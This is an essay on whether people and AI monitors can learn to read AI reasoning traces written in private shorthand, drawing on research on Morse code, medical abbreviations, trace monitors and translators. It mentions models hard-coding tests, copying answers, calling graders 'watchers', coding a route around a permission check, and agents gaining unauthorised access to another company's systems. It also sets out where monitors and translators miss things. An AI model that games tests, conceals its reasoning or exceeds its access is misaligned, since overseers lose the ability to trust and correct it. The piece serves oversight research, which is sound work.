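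Looking for the reason behind a step is a better way to fill a gap than guessing from the writer's habits, because a mathematician who can't find a reason has found a possible mistake. Pierpont also warns against guessing in Morse, because operators who try to guess what comes next can miss some of what follows. Looking for the reason works only for steps that follow from what is on the page, so it can't show which of two equally good routes the delivery model picked.

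The mathematicians also disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid, even though the arguments were short and in a notation they had used for years. A developer who relies on trained readers therefore shouldn't assume that one is enough. If two readers with the same training disagree about a trace, the developer learns that at least one of them can't be relied on for that kind of trace.

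People can learn some of this skill quickly. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, gave undergraduates a short lesson in explaining each line of a proof to themselves, by asking how it followed from earlier lines and from what they already knew. These students then understood proofs better than those who hadn't had the lesson, and they moved their attention around the proofs more. The benefit was still there weeks later. Since the lesson taught a general way of reading proofs, something similar might help people read reasoning traces from many models.

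Checking other people's documents may take longer to learn. *Application research of learning curve in the training of pharmacists* followed trainees learning to review prescriptions for narcotic and psychotropic drugs. It concludes that they had got over the learning curve by about the 700th prescription, although the equation it fits to their results peaks at about the 960th. Either way, the trainees needed hundreds of examples in a narrow field with written rules.

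### Help that gets in the way

If novices and experts read differently, a text that suits one group may not suit the other. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller, 2003) reviews experiments in which help for novices stopped working, or became harmful, as people learned. In one series, trainees in electrical trades at first learned more from wiring diagrams that had explanations written into them. After more training in the same field, they did better with the diagrams alone.

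Kalyuga and colleagues explain this by the limits of working memory. A novice needs the explanation to make sense of the diagram. An expert already knows what is in the explanation but still has to read it and match it to what they know, which leaves less attention for the diagram.

The effect is an argument against making every trace easy for ordinary readers. A model that explains what a pointer is every time it reasons about computer memory would slow down the programmers best able to check its work, who skim when they are tired. The effect also supports using a translator, since the developer can keep the original for specialists and give everyone else the translation.

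But the experiments measured how much people learned, whereas an overseer wants to find problems. Redundant explanations also take only some of a specialist's time and attention, while an ordinary reader may not understand the trace at all without them. The reversal applies to explanations of things the expert already knows, so it gives no reason to leave out the model's plans, which no reader knows in advance.

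### Notes to oneself and remarks to someone else

Telegraph messages, proofs and wiring diagrams are written for other people, but a trace usually has no intended reader except the model itself, which makes it more like a note that someone writes as a reminder. In *"Inner Speech" and "External Speech"*, Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer (1968) had students name a set of colours, either so that they could recognise the colours later or so that someone else could. When the students came back, they tried to match names to colours. They did best with names they had made up themselves, less well with names that someone else had written for other people, and worst with names that someone else had written for private use.

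Fussell and Krauss (1989), in *The Effects of Intended Audience on Message Production and Comprehension*, used abstract line drawings to repeat the comparison between descriptions people write for themselves and those they write for others. The descriptions for others were more than twice as long, while the private ones more often just said what the drawing looked like to the writer. Students later picked out the right drawing nearly nine times in ten from their own descriptions, about six times in ten from descriptions other people had written for others, and about half the time from other people's private descriptions.

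Writing for someone else helped, but it closed well under half of the gap between a stranger and the person who wrote the note. The rest came from things the writers couldn't or didn't put into words, such as how a drawing had struck them at the time. So even a model that sincerely tried to write for its overseers might leave them understanding much less than it did. Strangers with no training still got about half of the private notes right, far more than they would have by chance, because they shared the writers' language and much of their experience. A model's shorthand also comes from human text, which may be why Gemini could follow so much BabelTele.

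It also helps to know the writer. In another experiment from 1989, *Understanding Friends and Strangers*, Fussell and Krauss found that students understood a friend's descriptions of abstract drawings somewhat better than a stranger's, and their own best of all. Friends have a lot of practice with each other's ways of talking, but not with describing abstract drawings, so the experiment doesn't show how much deliberate practice could help.

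Writers use shorthand that saves them effort but makes more work for the reader, even when they know that someone else will read the message. Kemp (2010), in *Texting vs. txtng*, had 61 Australian undergraduates read and write text messages in standard English and with abbreviations such as "u" for "you". The abbreviated messages were quicker to write, but took nearly twice as long to read and caused more reading errors. The students had grown up with this shorthand, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of the extra time. A length penalty creates the same imbalance because it is based on how many tokens the model uses, regardless of how long they take to read.

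An overseer is also like someone overhearing a conversation, and people understand less of what they overhear than of what is said to them. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had one person tell another how to arrange 12 abstract figures, six times. The speaker used an average of about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last. The description of one figure went from a person who is ice skating with two arms stuck out in front to "the ice skater".

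Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, recorded conversations in which one student told another how to arrange a set of figures, over several rounds. They then played the recordings to other students, who tried to arrange the same figures. The students who had been arranging figures in the original conversations placed 99% correctly. Students who heard the recording from the beginning placed 88% correctly, and those who heard it only from the third round placed 68%.

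The students who started listening late had missed the long descriptions, so "the ice skater" meant little to them. To explain why students who had heard every word also struggled, Schober and Clark argue that people in conversation keep explaining until the listener shows that they have understood, and then move on. The listener can ask "wait, which arm?", but an overhearer can't, and the speaker may move on before the overhearer has understood.

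The drop from 88% to 68% may be the more useful finding for oversight because developers can do something about it. An AI agent that works for hours may introduce a label early, such as "path B" for a way around a permission check, and use only the label after that. A monitor that receives only the last few thousand tokens is then like the late starters. Showing it the passage where the label first appears would take less work than retraining the model or teaching the monitor new vocabulary.

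The gap between 99% and 88% may be smaller for traces than it was for the students, because a reader can reread a trace as often as necessary and no listener's questions shape what a model writes for itself. But the model learned things in training that aren't in the trace, and nothing prompts it to explain when an overseer is lost.

Speakers can also use shared knowledge to hide their meaning from others. Clark and Schaefer (1987), in *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers*, asked pairs of friends to identify pictures to each other without revealing to a third person in the room which pictures they meant. The friends did this by referring to experiences only the two of them shared. Copies of the same model have far more in common than any two friends. A reader who has learned a model's style from writing that conceals nothing could still miss a reference designed to exclude them.

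### How hospitals deal with their own shorthand

For decades, medicine has faced the same choice as AI developers. Doctors and nurses write in a hurry, other staff have to act on what they write, and patients increasingly read it too. In 2021, Grossman Liu and colleagues published a database of more than 100,000 medical abbreviations with about 170,000 meanings.

Training in one specialty doesn't make someone a good reader of another's notes. Sheppard and colleagues (*Ambiguous Abbreviations*, 2008) collected abbreviations from children's medical records at a British hospital and asked staff what they meant. Paediatric doctors recognised between 56% and 94% of them, and other health professionals between 31% and 63%. All the staff were trained to read medical English, but many lacked practice with paediatric notes.

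One way to help patients understand medical abbreviations is to write the words out. Grossman Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in a randomised trial with 60 patients, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension of Their Health Records*. The patients understood 62% of ten common abbreviations, including "hrs" for hours and "HTN" for hypertension, as doctors write them, and 95% when the records spelled them out.

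This is a large improvement for very little effort, and doctors don't have to change how they write, because someone else can expand the abbreviations afterwards. But the trial tested only whether patients knew what each term meant, not whether they could tell that something was wrong with their treatment, which would be closer to what an overseer does. The expansions were also known to be correct, whereas a translator of model traces has no dictionary of the model's terms.

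Even in medicine, choosing the right expansion can be hard because many abbreviations have several meanings. In *Deciphering Clinical Abbreviations with a Privacy Protecting Machine Learning System*, Rajkomar and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to expand abbreviations, using ordinary web pages in which they had replaced words with abbreviations. On short invented notes, the model was about 98% accurate, compared with about 89% for qualified doctors. The method needs a large supply of plain text that researchers can abbreviate themselves, so that they always know the right answer. To apply it to an AI model's shorthand, a developer would first have to find out which plain words the shorthand stands for.

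For staff, hospitals mostly rely on training, but they ban some abbreviations altogether. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced a list of these in 2004:

| Don't write | Meaning | What a reader may take it for | Write instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Unit | 0, 4 or "cc" | unit |
| IU | International unit | IV (into a vein) or 10 | international unit |
| Q.D. or Q.O.D. | Daily or every other day | Each other | daily or every other day |
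| 1.0 mg | 1 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg |
| .1 mg | 0.1 mg | 1 mg | 0.1 mg |
| MS | Morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate | The other drug | The drug's full name |

These abbreviations are all familiar to clinicians. Every nurse knows that "U" means unit, and a patient is in no danger from not knowing it. The Joint Commission chose them because a trained reader can mistake them for something else without noticing, and could then give the patient ten times the right dose. A developer could apply the same principle to a model's vocabulary. Strange words such as o3's "overshadow" would be a low priority, since readers can at least see that they need explaining. Words like "watchers", which seem to need no explanation, would be a higher priority, especially in passages about permissions, deception or what the user is allowed to know.

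*The Impact of Abbreviations on Patient Safety* (Brunetti, Santell and Hicks, 2007) examined about 643,000 medication errors that American health facilities reported between 2004 and 2006. It attributed 4.7% of the errors to abbreviations. "QD" alone accounted for 43% of those, so a short list of abbreviations can cover a large share of such errors. The figures show that staff kept using banned abbreviations, but not how much the ban helped, because the reports were voluntary and all came from after it.

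*A Randomized-Controlled Trial of Computerized Alerts to Reduce Unapproved Medication Abbreviation Use* (Myers et al., 2011) tested a way to change that habit. The researchers divided 59 doctors into three groups. When a doctor in the first group typed a banned abbreviation, the software made them correct it themselves. In the second group, the software corrected it for them, and the third group got no alerts. The researchers then looked at the doctors' handwritten notes, which the software couldn't check. All three groups used fewer banned abbreviations over time, but the doctors who had to make their own corrections improved the most, even though their knowledge of which abbreviations were banned didn't improve.

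The writers' habits changed in a setting where nobody was enforcing the rule. The doctors whose text the software fixed had less reason to change, and so may a model whose traces go through a translator. But the doctors had nothing to gain by hiding what they had prescribed, so the trial doesn't show whether writers with something to hide would respond to a ban on a suspicious word by leaving out the thought. That is the main worry with rewards for readable reasoning.

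### When the code changes after the lesson

Morse operators could use what they had learned for the rest of their careers because the code hardly changed. Schools taught it, and new operators could learn from experienced ones. A model's wording, by contrast, may change with each training run, and nobody knows how much of a reader's skill would still apply afterwards.

Suppose that learning to read one model's shorthand takes 55 hours, like learning Morse at 12 words a minute, and that the developer replaces the model every three months. A full-time reader works about 520 hours in that time and would spend 11% of them learning. The share would be 3% for a reader who learned as quickly as the fastest Morse students (18 hours) and 21% for one who took as long as the slowest (110 hours). A large company could give a few specialists this much time to learn, but it would be too much to expect of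 every user who might want to check a trace. If the developer replaced the model every two weeks, the average reader would spend more than two thirds of their working time learning.

These figures assume that the reader starts from scratch with each new version, which is probably too pessimistic, since models inherit much of their style from earlier models' traces. But a reader who can follow most of a new version may not notice that a familiar word now means something else, whereas one who can't follow it at all will ask for help. Developers would need to retest their readers on each new version, using traces whose meaning they had established in some other way.

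The other main difficulty is establishing what the writer meant. A Morse teacher knows what the message was, and Fussell and Krauss knew which drawing each note described, so they could tell a learner whether an answer was right. A reasoning trace often has no such record. A developer can ask the model what it meant by "watchers", just as one can ask a colleague about a scribbled note. But the reply is new text that may be a plausible guess, and a model that was hiding something would have a reason to mislead.

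Readers can check their interpretation of a model's reasoning in a way that isn't possible with a human writer. A developer can restart the model from the same point in its reasoning as many times as necessary and change a single word. If the model continues in the same way when "graders" replaces "watchers", but differently when "bystanders" does, that is evidence that "watchers" means graders. Levy and colleagues removed sentences from traces for a related purpose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two words can lead to the same next step without meaning the same thing, and the test doesn't work for a word that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Still, it could give trainee readers some of the feedback that a Morse student gets from a teacher.

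## Can an overseer be trained to read what ordinary readers cannot?

To teach a reader how a model writes, a developer needs examples whose meaning is already known. Restarting the model with one word changed can supply some, but this is slow. The table lists five ways to train or equip a reader and where the correct readings could come from in each.

| Reader | Source of correct readings | Main weakness |
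|---|---|---|
| A person | What the model did next, or how it reacted to a changed word | Misses thoughts the model never acted on |
| A monitor fine-tuned on traces | The model's outputs, or another reader's judgement | The monitor copies that reader's mistakes |
| A sibling with the same training as the model | None, if the sibling has picked up the same habits | It may have picked up different ones |
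| A monitor that thinks for longer or asks questions | None for thinking, the model itself for questions | The model may give a misleading reply |
| A translator | Records of when the model uses each expression, or tests of the finished translation | A fluent translation can be wrong |

### Lessons for people

None of the experiments described so far taught human readers a drifted model's way of writing. But OpenAI's researchers learned from reading many of o3's traces that "watchers" often meant graders. So people can evidently pick up some of a model's vocabulary, but this doesn't show how accurately they would read new traces.

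A course could have trainees predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning, then check their predictions against what it did. A trainee reads a coding trace as far as "hc t1 t2", says what program the model will write, and then sees the program. After enough examples, most trainees would probably work out that "hc" means hard-code. The developer already has the programs, so no expert is needed to mark the answers. The exercise would work less well for "don't tell the user yet", because the model may change its plan, or tell the user so much later that the trainee doesn't connect it with the earlier reasoning.

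Developers could also rewrite plain traces in the model's vocabulary and have trainees recover the originals, much as Rajkomar and colleagues made training data by abbreviating ordinary text. Such exercises could teach trainees only what the first readers had already worked out.

### Fine-tuning a monitor

A monitor can study far more examples than a person can. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter monitor on 17,812 questions about 8,796 traces. Some questions were specific, such as whether a claim that leading scientists favoured answer B had pushed the monitored model towards B. Others were broad, such as whether the model had given in to outside pressure. The monitor learned to answer yes or no from the question, the task and the trace.

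Where the model's output settled a question, the researchers took the correct answer from it. Otherwise, language models read and judged the whole trace, and people audited the judgements. The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the models and auditors understood the trace. If the labelling model takes "watchers" literally and the auditors don't notice, the monitor will learn to do the same.

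The scores below combine catches and false alarms in the same way as Xiong and colleagues' score, but run from 0 to 100.

| Monitor and traces | Specific questions | Broad questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model, original traces | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| OwlSight, original traces | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| OwlSight, compressed traces | 65.5 | 60.8 |
| OwlSight, disguised traces | 63.5 | 56.4 |

OwlSight only slightly outperformed a much larger general-purpose model on specific questions, but it was clearly better on broad ones, where the monitor has to determine what counts as a yes. Most of the traces were presumably in ordinary language, so the training probably improved OwlSight's judgement more than its ability to read them. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the training reduced elicitation error rather than the information gap.

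OwlSight also worked on traces from two models that hadn't supplied any of its training data. It usually beat the general-purpose monitors on these traces, but when judging whether one of the models had followed instructions, it scored only 15, compared with 36 for the best general-purpose monitor. A monitor that works across models would save developers from training a new one for each release, but this ability is different from interpreting one model's private vocabulary.

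The result for compressed traces is encouraging but provides little evidence about that vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shortened finished traces and, like the models that wrote BabelTele, had instructions to preserve the important content. OwlSight also hadn't been trained on compressed traces, so the test doesn't show how much a monitor could gain from training on a model's own shorthand.

The averages also hide a large failure. OwlSight's score for detecting sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) on specific questions fell from 74.7 to 34.0 when more neutral wording replaced the obvious cues. Most of its other scores changed much less.

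Very long traces cause a further problem. To save memory, OwlSight splits them into overlapping windows, scores each one and averages the two highest scores. This can leave the monitor scoring a window that contains a label but not the earlier passage that explains it.

### Reading a sibling's traces

If a model gets its habits from its training, another model with the same training might share them and understand its reasoning without being taught to. Sullivan and Koller tested this with their runs on school mathematics. Each trained model had four siblings with the same base model, data and training method but different random seeds. The siblings replaced the ordinary readers in the same prediction test.

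The table gives the legibility gap for both kinds of reader. As before, a negative gap favours SFT.

| Base model | Ordinary readers, best versions | Siblings, best versions | Siblings, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Siblings trained with RLVR read each other's traces less well than siblings trained with SFT for Llama and Gemma, but better for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller therefore warn that a monitor may fail to understand a model even if both were trained on the same data.

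Skill at arithmetic may explain part of the pattern, because a reader has to finish a half-complete derivation to predict its answer. Llama and Gemma solved more problems after SFT than after RLVR, while Qwen solved fewer, so in each case the siblings that read better also solved more problems. But the direction of each result stayed the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The SFT siblings had also all imitated the same worked solutions, which would give them a common style even if RLVR caused no unusual drift.

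None of the siblings trained on the traces they had to read. Each had learned to solve the problems in its own way, and the only help in its instructions was two examples in ordinary English. The experiment shows that the same training doesn't always produce the same habits, but it doesn't test whether a reader could learn to read the target model by studying a thousand of its traces. For this task, the correct readings would already be available, because the target states its own answer at the end.

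### More thinking and more questions

A developer can also give a monitor more computation without training it further. In its December 2025 tests, OpenAI had monitors of different sizes read the traces of GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better when they reasoned for longer. In another test, where the monitor oversaw o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could see o4-mini's trace than when it saw only the actions and answer.

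Extra computation can help a reader fill in a missing step, compare two distant passages or work out an abbreviation from its context. A monitor might decipher "hc t1 t2" this way, especially if hard-coding comes up earlier in the trace. But extra computation is less likely to help with a word like "scoreboard", which seems to need no explanation.

The monitor can also ask the model about its reasoning. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original question, trace and answer still in context. The monitor could then read both the new answer and the new reasoning behind it.

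Asking the models follow-up questions generally made them easier to monitor, particularly when they had done little reasoning the first time. Asking repeatedly helped more. Showing the monitor the new reasoning along with the new answers helped more than showing it the answers alone. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the models' reasoning revealed information that their answers left out. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and describe the results as preliminary.

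An overseer can save follow-up questions for suspicious cases, so they needn't add much work. But the most informative part of the reply is another trace, which may be in the same hard-to-read style as the first. OpenAI's finding about the answers is another reason to check the model's definitions of its own terms before training a reader on them.

### Translating without a dictionary

Translating a trace is harder than monitoring it, because a translator has to restate everything that matters in the trace, while a monitor only has to answer one question about it. Machine translation between human languages usually relies on texts that exist in both languages, but developers have no such texts for a model's private vocabulary.

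Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed a way to translate between English and the messages neural networks send each other. They studied small networks that cooperated by exchanging lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. Pairs of people played the same game and sent each other messages in English. The researchers treated a network's message and an English one as having the same meaning if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

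Let $\beta(z,c)$ be the probabilities that a listener gives to the sender's possible situations after receiving message $z$ in context $c$. The mismatch between a message $z$ and a possible translation $z'$ is

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(z,c)\,\|\,\beta(z',c)\big)\big]$$

where the average is over contexts in which the messages might occur. The best translation is the English message with the smallest mismatch.

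The same method could work for the delivery model's code words. A developer would collect every trace that contains "Kestrel" and find that the model always planned to take route 6. "Take route 6" gives a listener the same belief, so the mismatch is zero. "Take one of the two coastal routes" has a mismatch of one bit, and "Take one of the eight routes" has a mismatch of three bits.

Andreas and colleagues explain why a translator shouldn't just choose whatever message makes the listener act correctly. Suppose a listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, but its language has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". The only shape with few sides is large, while the two with many sides are a large hexagon and a small shape. To make sure the listener pulls the right lever for the hexagon, the translator has to say that it has few sides, so the listener acts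 correctly but on a false belief.

If a developer rewarded a translator when overseers made the right decision, the translator could learn to misrepresent what the model wrote. For example, if overseers tended to ignore vague warnings, it might learn to turn a vague remark about deleting files into a definite plan. More overseers would step in when they should, but they would be misinformed about what the model had written.

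Matching beliefs avoids that incentive and still limits how much reward the listener can lose. For a simplified class of games with rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues prove that if the mismatch is at most $D$, measured in natural-log units, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. This guarantee has the same form as Anwar and colleagues' guarantee for monitors and is equally loose.

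The translations worked well for a game about naming colours, but much less well for the driving game. In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to say which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages and 77% of the time with messages from people, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated listener agreed with real people on 77% of driving judgements.

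This method takes its correct readings from records of the situations in which each message occurs. A developer has many such records for a reasoning model, including the task, the files and the results of its actions. They could show that "watchers" tends to appear when the model has signs that someone is grading it. They would show less about what the model intends to do about the grader, because they don't include its intentions.

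*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) describes a method that uses even less information. A wrong translator sometimes turns a sensible message into nonsense, so each new message can rule out some candidate translators. In one simulation, the researchers hid the correct translator among 100,000 random ones.

If half of all possible translations are nonsense, each message rules out about half of the wrong candidates, and about 17 messages should eliminate nearly all of them. If only a tenth are nonsense, it takes about 110. Real mistakes are less random than this calculation assumes. Reading "watchers" as bystanders makes sense in many sentences, so this method might never rule it out.

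### A translator that writes for a checker

In February 2026, Kim and Lee proposed judging a translation by whether a smaller model can check it. Their decoupled prover-verifier game has separate models for finding an answer and justifying it:

1. A solver learns to get as many answers right as possible, and then stays fixed.
2. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it should keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and should argue convincingly for a wrong one.
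3. A smaller verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from both roles. The next round starts with fresh copies of the translator and verifier, but keeps earlier translations as examples.

Suppose a translation keeps the solver's answer and the verifier scores it 0.5 above average. The translator's reward is 0.5 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The reward is −2 if the translator changes the answer or the translation scores below average. The translator therefore has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, but gains nothing by making a wrong answer more convincing than an average score requires.

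Kim and Lee prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier then fully accepts translations with right answers and rejects every solution with a wrong one. Real training only approximates this. In their tests on school mathematics, the solver and translator had 7 billion parameters each and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Adding the translator changed the solver's accuracy only from 57.0% to 56.9%.

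The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems. In the examples Kim and Lee looked at, its solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. In a preliminary experiment with an even smaller verifier, they saw only limited improvements in legibility.

Here the training data only has to include correct answers to the problems, so the method takes little human effort and nobody has to understand the solver's text. But this also means that a translation counts as faithful if it ends with the same answer, even if it replaces all of the reasoning.

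Suppose the model that had to find the longest side of a triangle wrote in shorthand that it had copied 5 from the answer key. A translator could replace this with "By Pythagoras, √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5", which keeps the answer. This would help a user check that 5 was right, but it would mislead an overseer who wanted to know whether the model had cheated.

### Catching a fluent mistake

A translator built on a language model can produce good English whether or not its translation of the trace is accurate. Someone who can't read the original is unlikely to notice a mistranslation, so the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the translation sounds.

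One possible check on a translation is whether a second model can reconstruct the original from it. The best evidence on this comes from natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method for translating a network's internal numerical states, called activations, into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how one modified copy of the model turns an activation into a few short pieces of English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. The first copy gets more reward when the second rebuilds the activation more accurately.

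Claude wrote the initial examples by summarising the text that came before each activation. These summaries gave the translator plausible descriptions to imitate, but they weren't known to be correct readings of the activation itself. A penalty then discouraged the translator from moving far from that style, because the reward for reconstruction doesn't require the text to be readable.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the translation identifies the original, not that it describes the original truthfully. Suppose the delivery model has one code word for route 5 and another for route 6, and a translator always swaps their meanings. The second model can learn the swap and recover every code word, even though every translation is false. The players in Jacob and colleagues' game could win with swapped meanings for the same reason.

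In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained these translators for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more useful information, but also more unsupported claims and badly written passages. Reconstruction correlated with a combined index of these faults at 0.78 to 0.96.

Four translators that Anthropic had released had similar faults. Between 76% and 93% of their claims either had no support in the text before the activation or contradicted it. In an example from one of Lek and colleagues' Qwen translators, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

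An unsupported claim may still be true, because an activation may contain something the preceding text doesn't mention. But inventing several incompatible names is clearly a mistake. Lek and colleagues also tried a richer form of reconstruction, which rewards the translator for describing the range of activations that fit its text. This kept most of the gains in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

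Reconstruction probably detects omissions better than inventions. If a translation leaves out something important, the second model has less information to reconstruct from. Lek and colleagues report that removing true claims from an explanation harms reconstruction more than removing false ones. But omitting a short remark may have little effect on the total score. A translator of long traces could drop "don't tell the user yet", and the second model could still rebuild nearly everything else.

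Another check is whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour from the translation alone, on tasks that the translator wasn't trained on. Lek and colleagues had a language model use translations to predict whether a model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. With Anthropic's released translators, the predictions scored between 65 and 84 out of 100. Yet at least three quarters of the claims in those translations were unsupported, so a translation can be useful for predicting behaviour even when most of its details are wrong.

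This check works better with pairs of very similar cases. An explanation that mentions only a loan doesn't help a reader distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book", so Lek and colleagues compared explanations for closely related texts with different answers. An overseer could do the same with a pair of traces, one containing "tell the user now" and the other "don't tell the user yet". The check should also measure how well the reader predicts without the translation, because a capable reader can often guess what a model will do from the task alone.

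Even good predictions leave out thoughts that don't affect the behaviour being tested. Predictions can also be accurate on average while missing rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand, a reader who always predicts honest work will be right 99.9% of the time.

Comparing independently trained translators is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two translators each misread one passage in ten, their mistakes are independent, and every passage has ten equally likely wrong readings. When they agree, they will be wrong about once in 800 times. If instead both misread one passage in twenty in the same way, and each independently misreads 5% of the rest, they will be wrong about once in 18 times when they agree.

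The second assumption may be more realistic for words like "watchers", since all language models learn the ordinary meaning first. Different random seeds wouldn't remove this shared tendency, though different base models and training data might help. Checking for agreement can still expose some faults that reconstruction misses. Lek and colleagues cite earlier work in which translators with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but made claims that differed in plausibility.

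A more demanding test is to change what the model is thinking and see whether its behaviour changes as the translation implies. In one Anthropic experiment, the translation indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, turned both versions back into activations and applied the difference to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

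Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the activation affects word choice, but they warn against reading too much into such experiments. In another experiment, researchers edited an explanation to describe even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's outputs changed. That might show the model had a belief about the reward, or it might have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction.

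A developer can extend the word-swapping test to whole passages of a trace by replacing each passage with its translation. If the model took route 6 after reading "Kestrel" but takes route 5 after reading the translation, something is wrong. If it takes route 6 both times, the translation has probably preserved what mattered for the choice of route, though it may have lost something that mattered only to the overseer.

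These tests also help a developer decide when to stop training a translator. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether translations of activations could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model or expose a silent fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training made performance on some tests worse. A developer who tracked only the reconstruction score could therefore keep training after the translator had become less useful for oversight.

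To check for omissions directly, a developer could insert remarks with known meanings into real traces and count how many appear in the translation. The remarks should include short refusals, exceptions and plans to withhold information, because a translator could drop any of these without making the rest harder to understand. The remarks would also have to be written in expressions the model uses, so the developer could only test the part of its vocabulary that someone has already deciphered.

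## Who needs to be able to read the reasoning, and how should a developer choose?

A translator that passes these tests still helps only the people who can use it and have reason to trust it. Those who rely on traces, or may one day need to, want different things from them:

| Reader | What they want to know | Could they learn one model's way of writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors | Whether anything in a session looks wrong | Yes, with retraining for new versions |
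| Company staff | Whether a flagged session is serious | A few specialists could |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company's account of its models is right | Yes, given time and access |
| Incident investigators | What the model was doing when something went wrong | Only if enough of its traces survive |
| Regulators | Whether a report or an audit is accurate | A few staff, for a few models |
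| Courts | What happened and who is responsible | No, they would depend on expert witnesses |
| Users | Whether to accept an answer or approve an action | No |

### Readers inside the company

Automated monitors read far more of the reasoning than people do. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents. miclchen reports in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the full record of each session, including the reasoning traces, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic falls outside the system. Staff see only the sessions that the monitor flags.

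A monitor is also the easiest reader to train, because the developer can teach it once and run thousands of copies. But to check the monitor, someone has to know what it should have caught. When the AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, it tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If people couldn't recognise cheating in a model's traces, they would have to find examples another way, such as from the model's actions.

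So a company that trains its monitors still needs some people who can read the traces themselves. They should read a random sample of sessions as well as the flagged ones, because reading only flagged sessions would give them little practice with those the monitor misses.

### Readers outside the company

Outside evaluators now work inside two leading AI developers. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

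Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators therefore see the private material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as the company does. These evaluators could plausibly learn a model's shorthand, since they can work with the model for months and ask the staff who know it best.

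The public would still have to take much of what they found on trust. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

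Evaluators can also disagree with the company about what the evidence means. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Neither document tests the reading of traces, but together they suggest that a second reader is worth having, even when the first is competent and has seen nearly everything.

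Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. If METR also needed Anthropic's translator to read the traces, it would depend on the company in one more way.

Investigators may not see a model's traces until after the model has caused harm, and by then the developer may have replaced it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Investigators can at least start reading any surviving traces that are in ordinary English, but if the model used its own vocabulary, they might have too few traces to learn it from and no working copy of the model to test their interpretations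 on.

Regulators may not hear of an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* cites a legal analysis which found that the state laws arguably didn't require a report. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, so auditors may become another group that needs to read traces.

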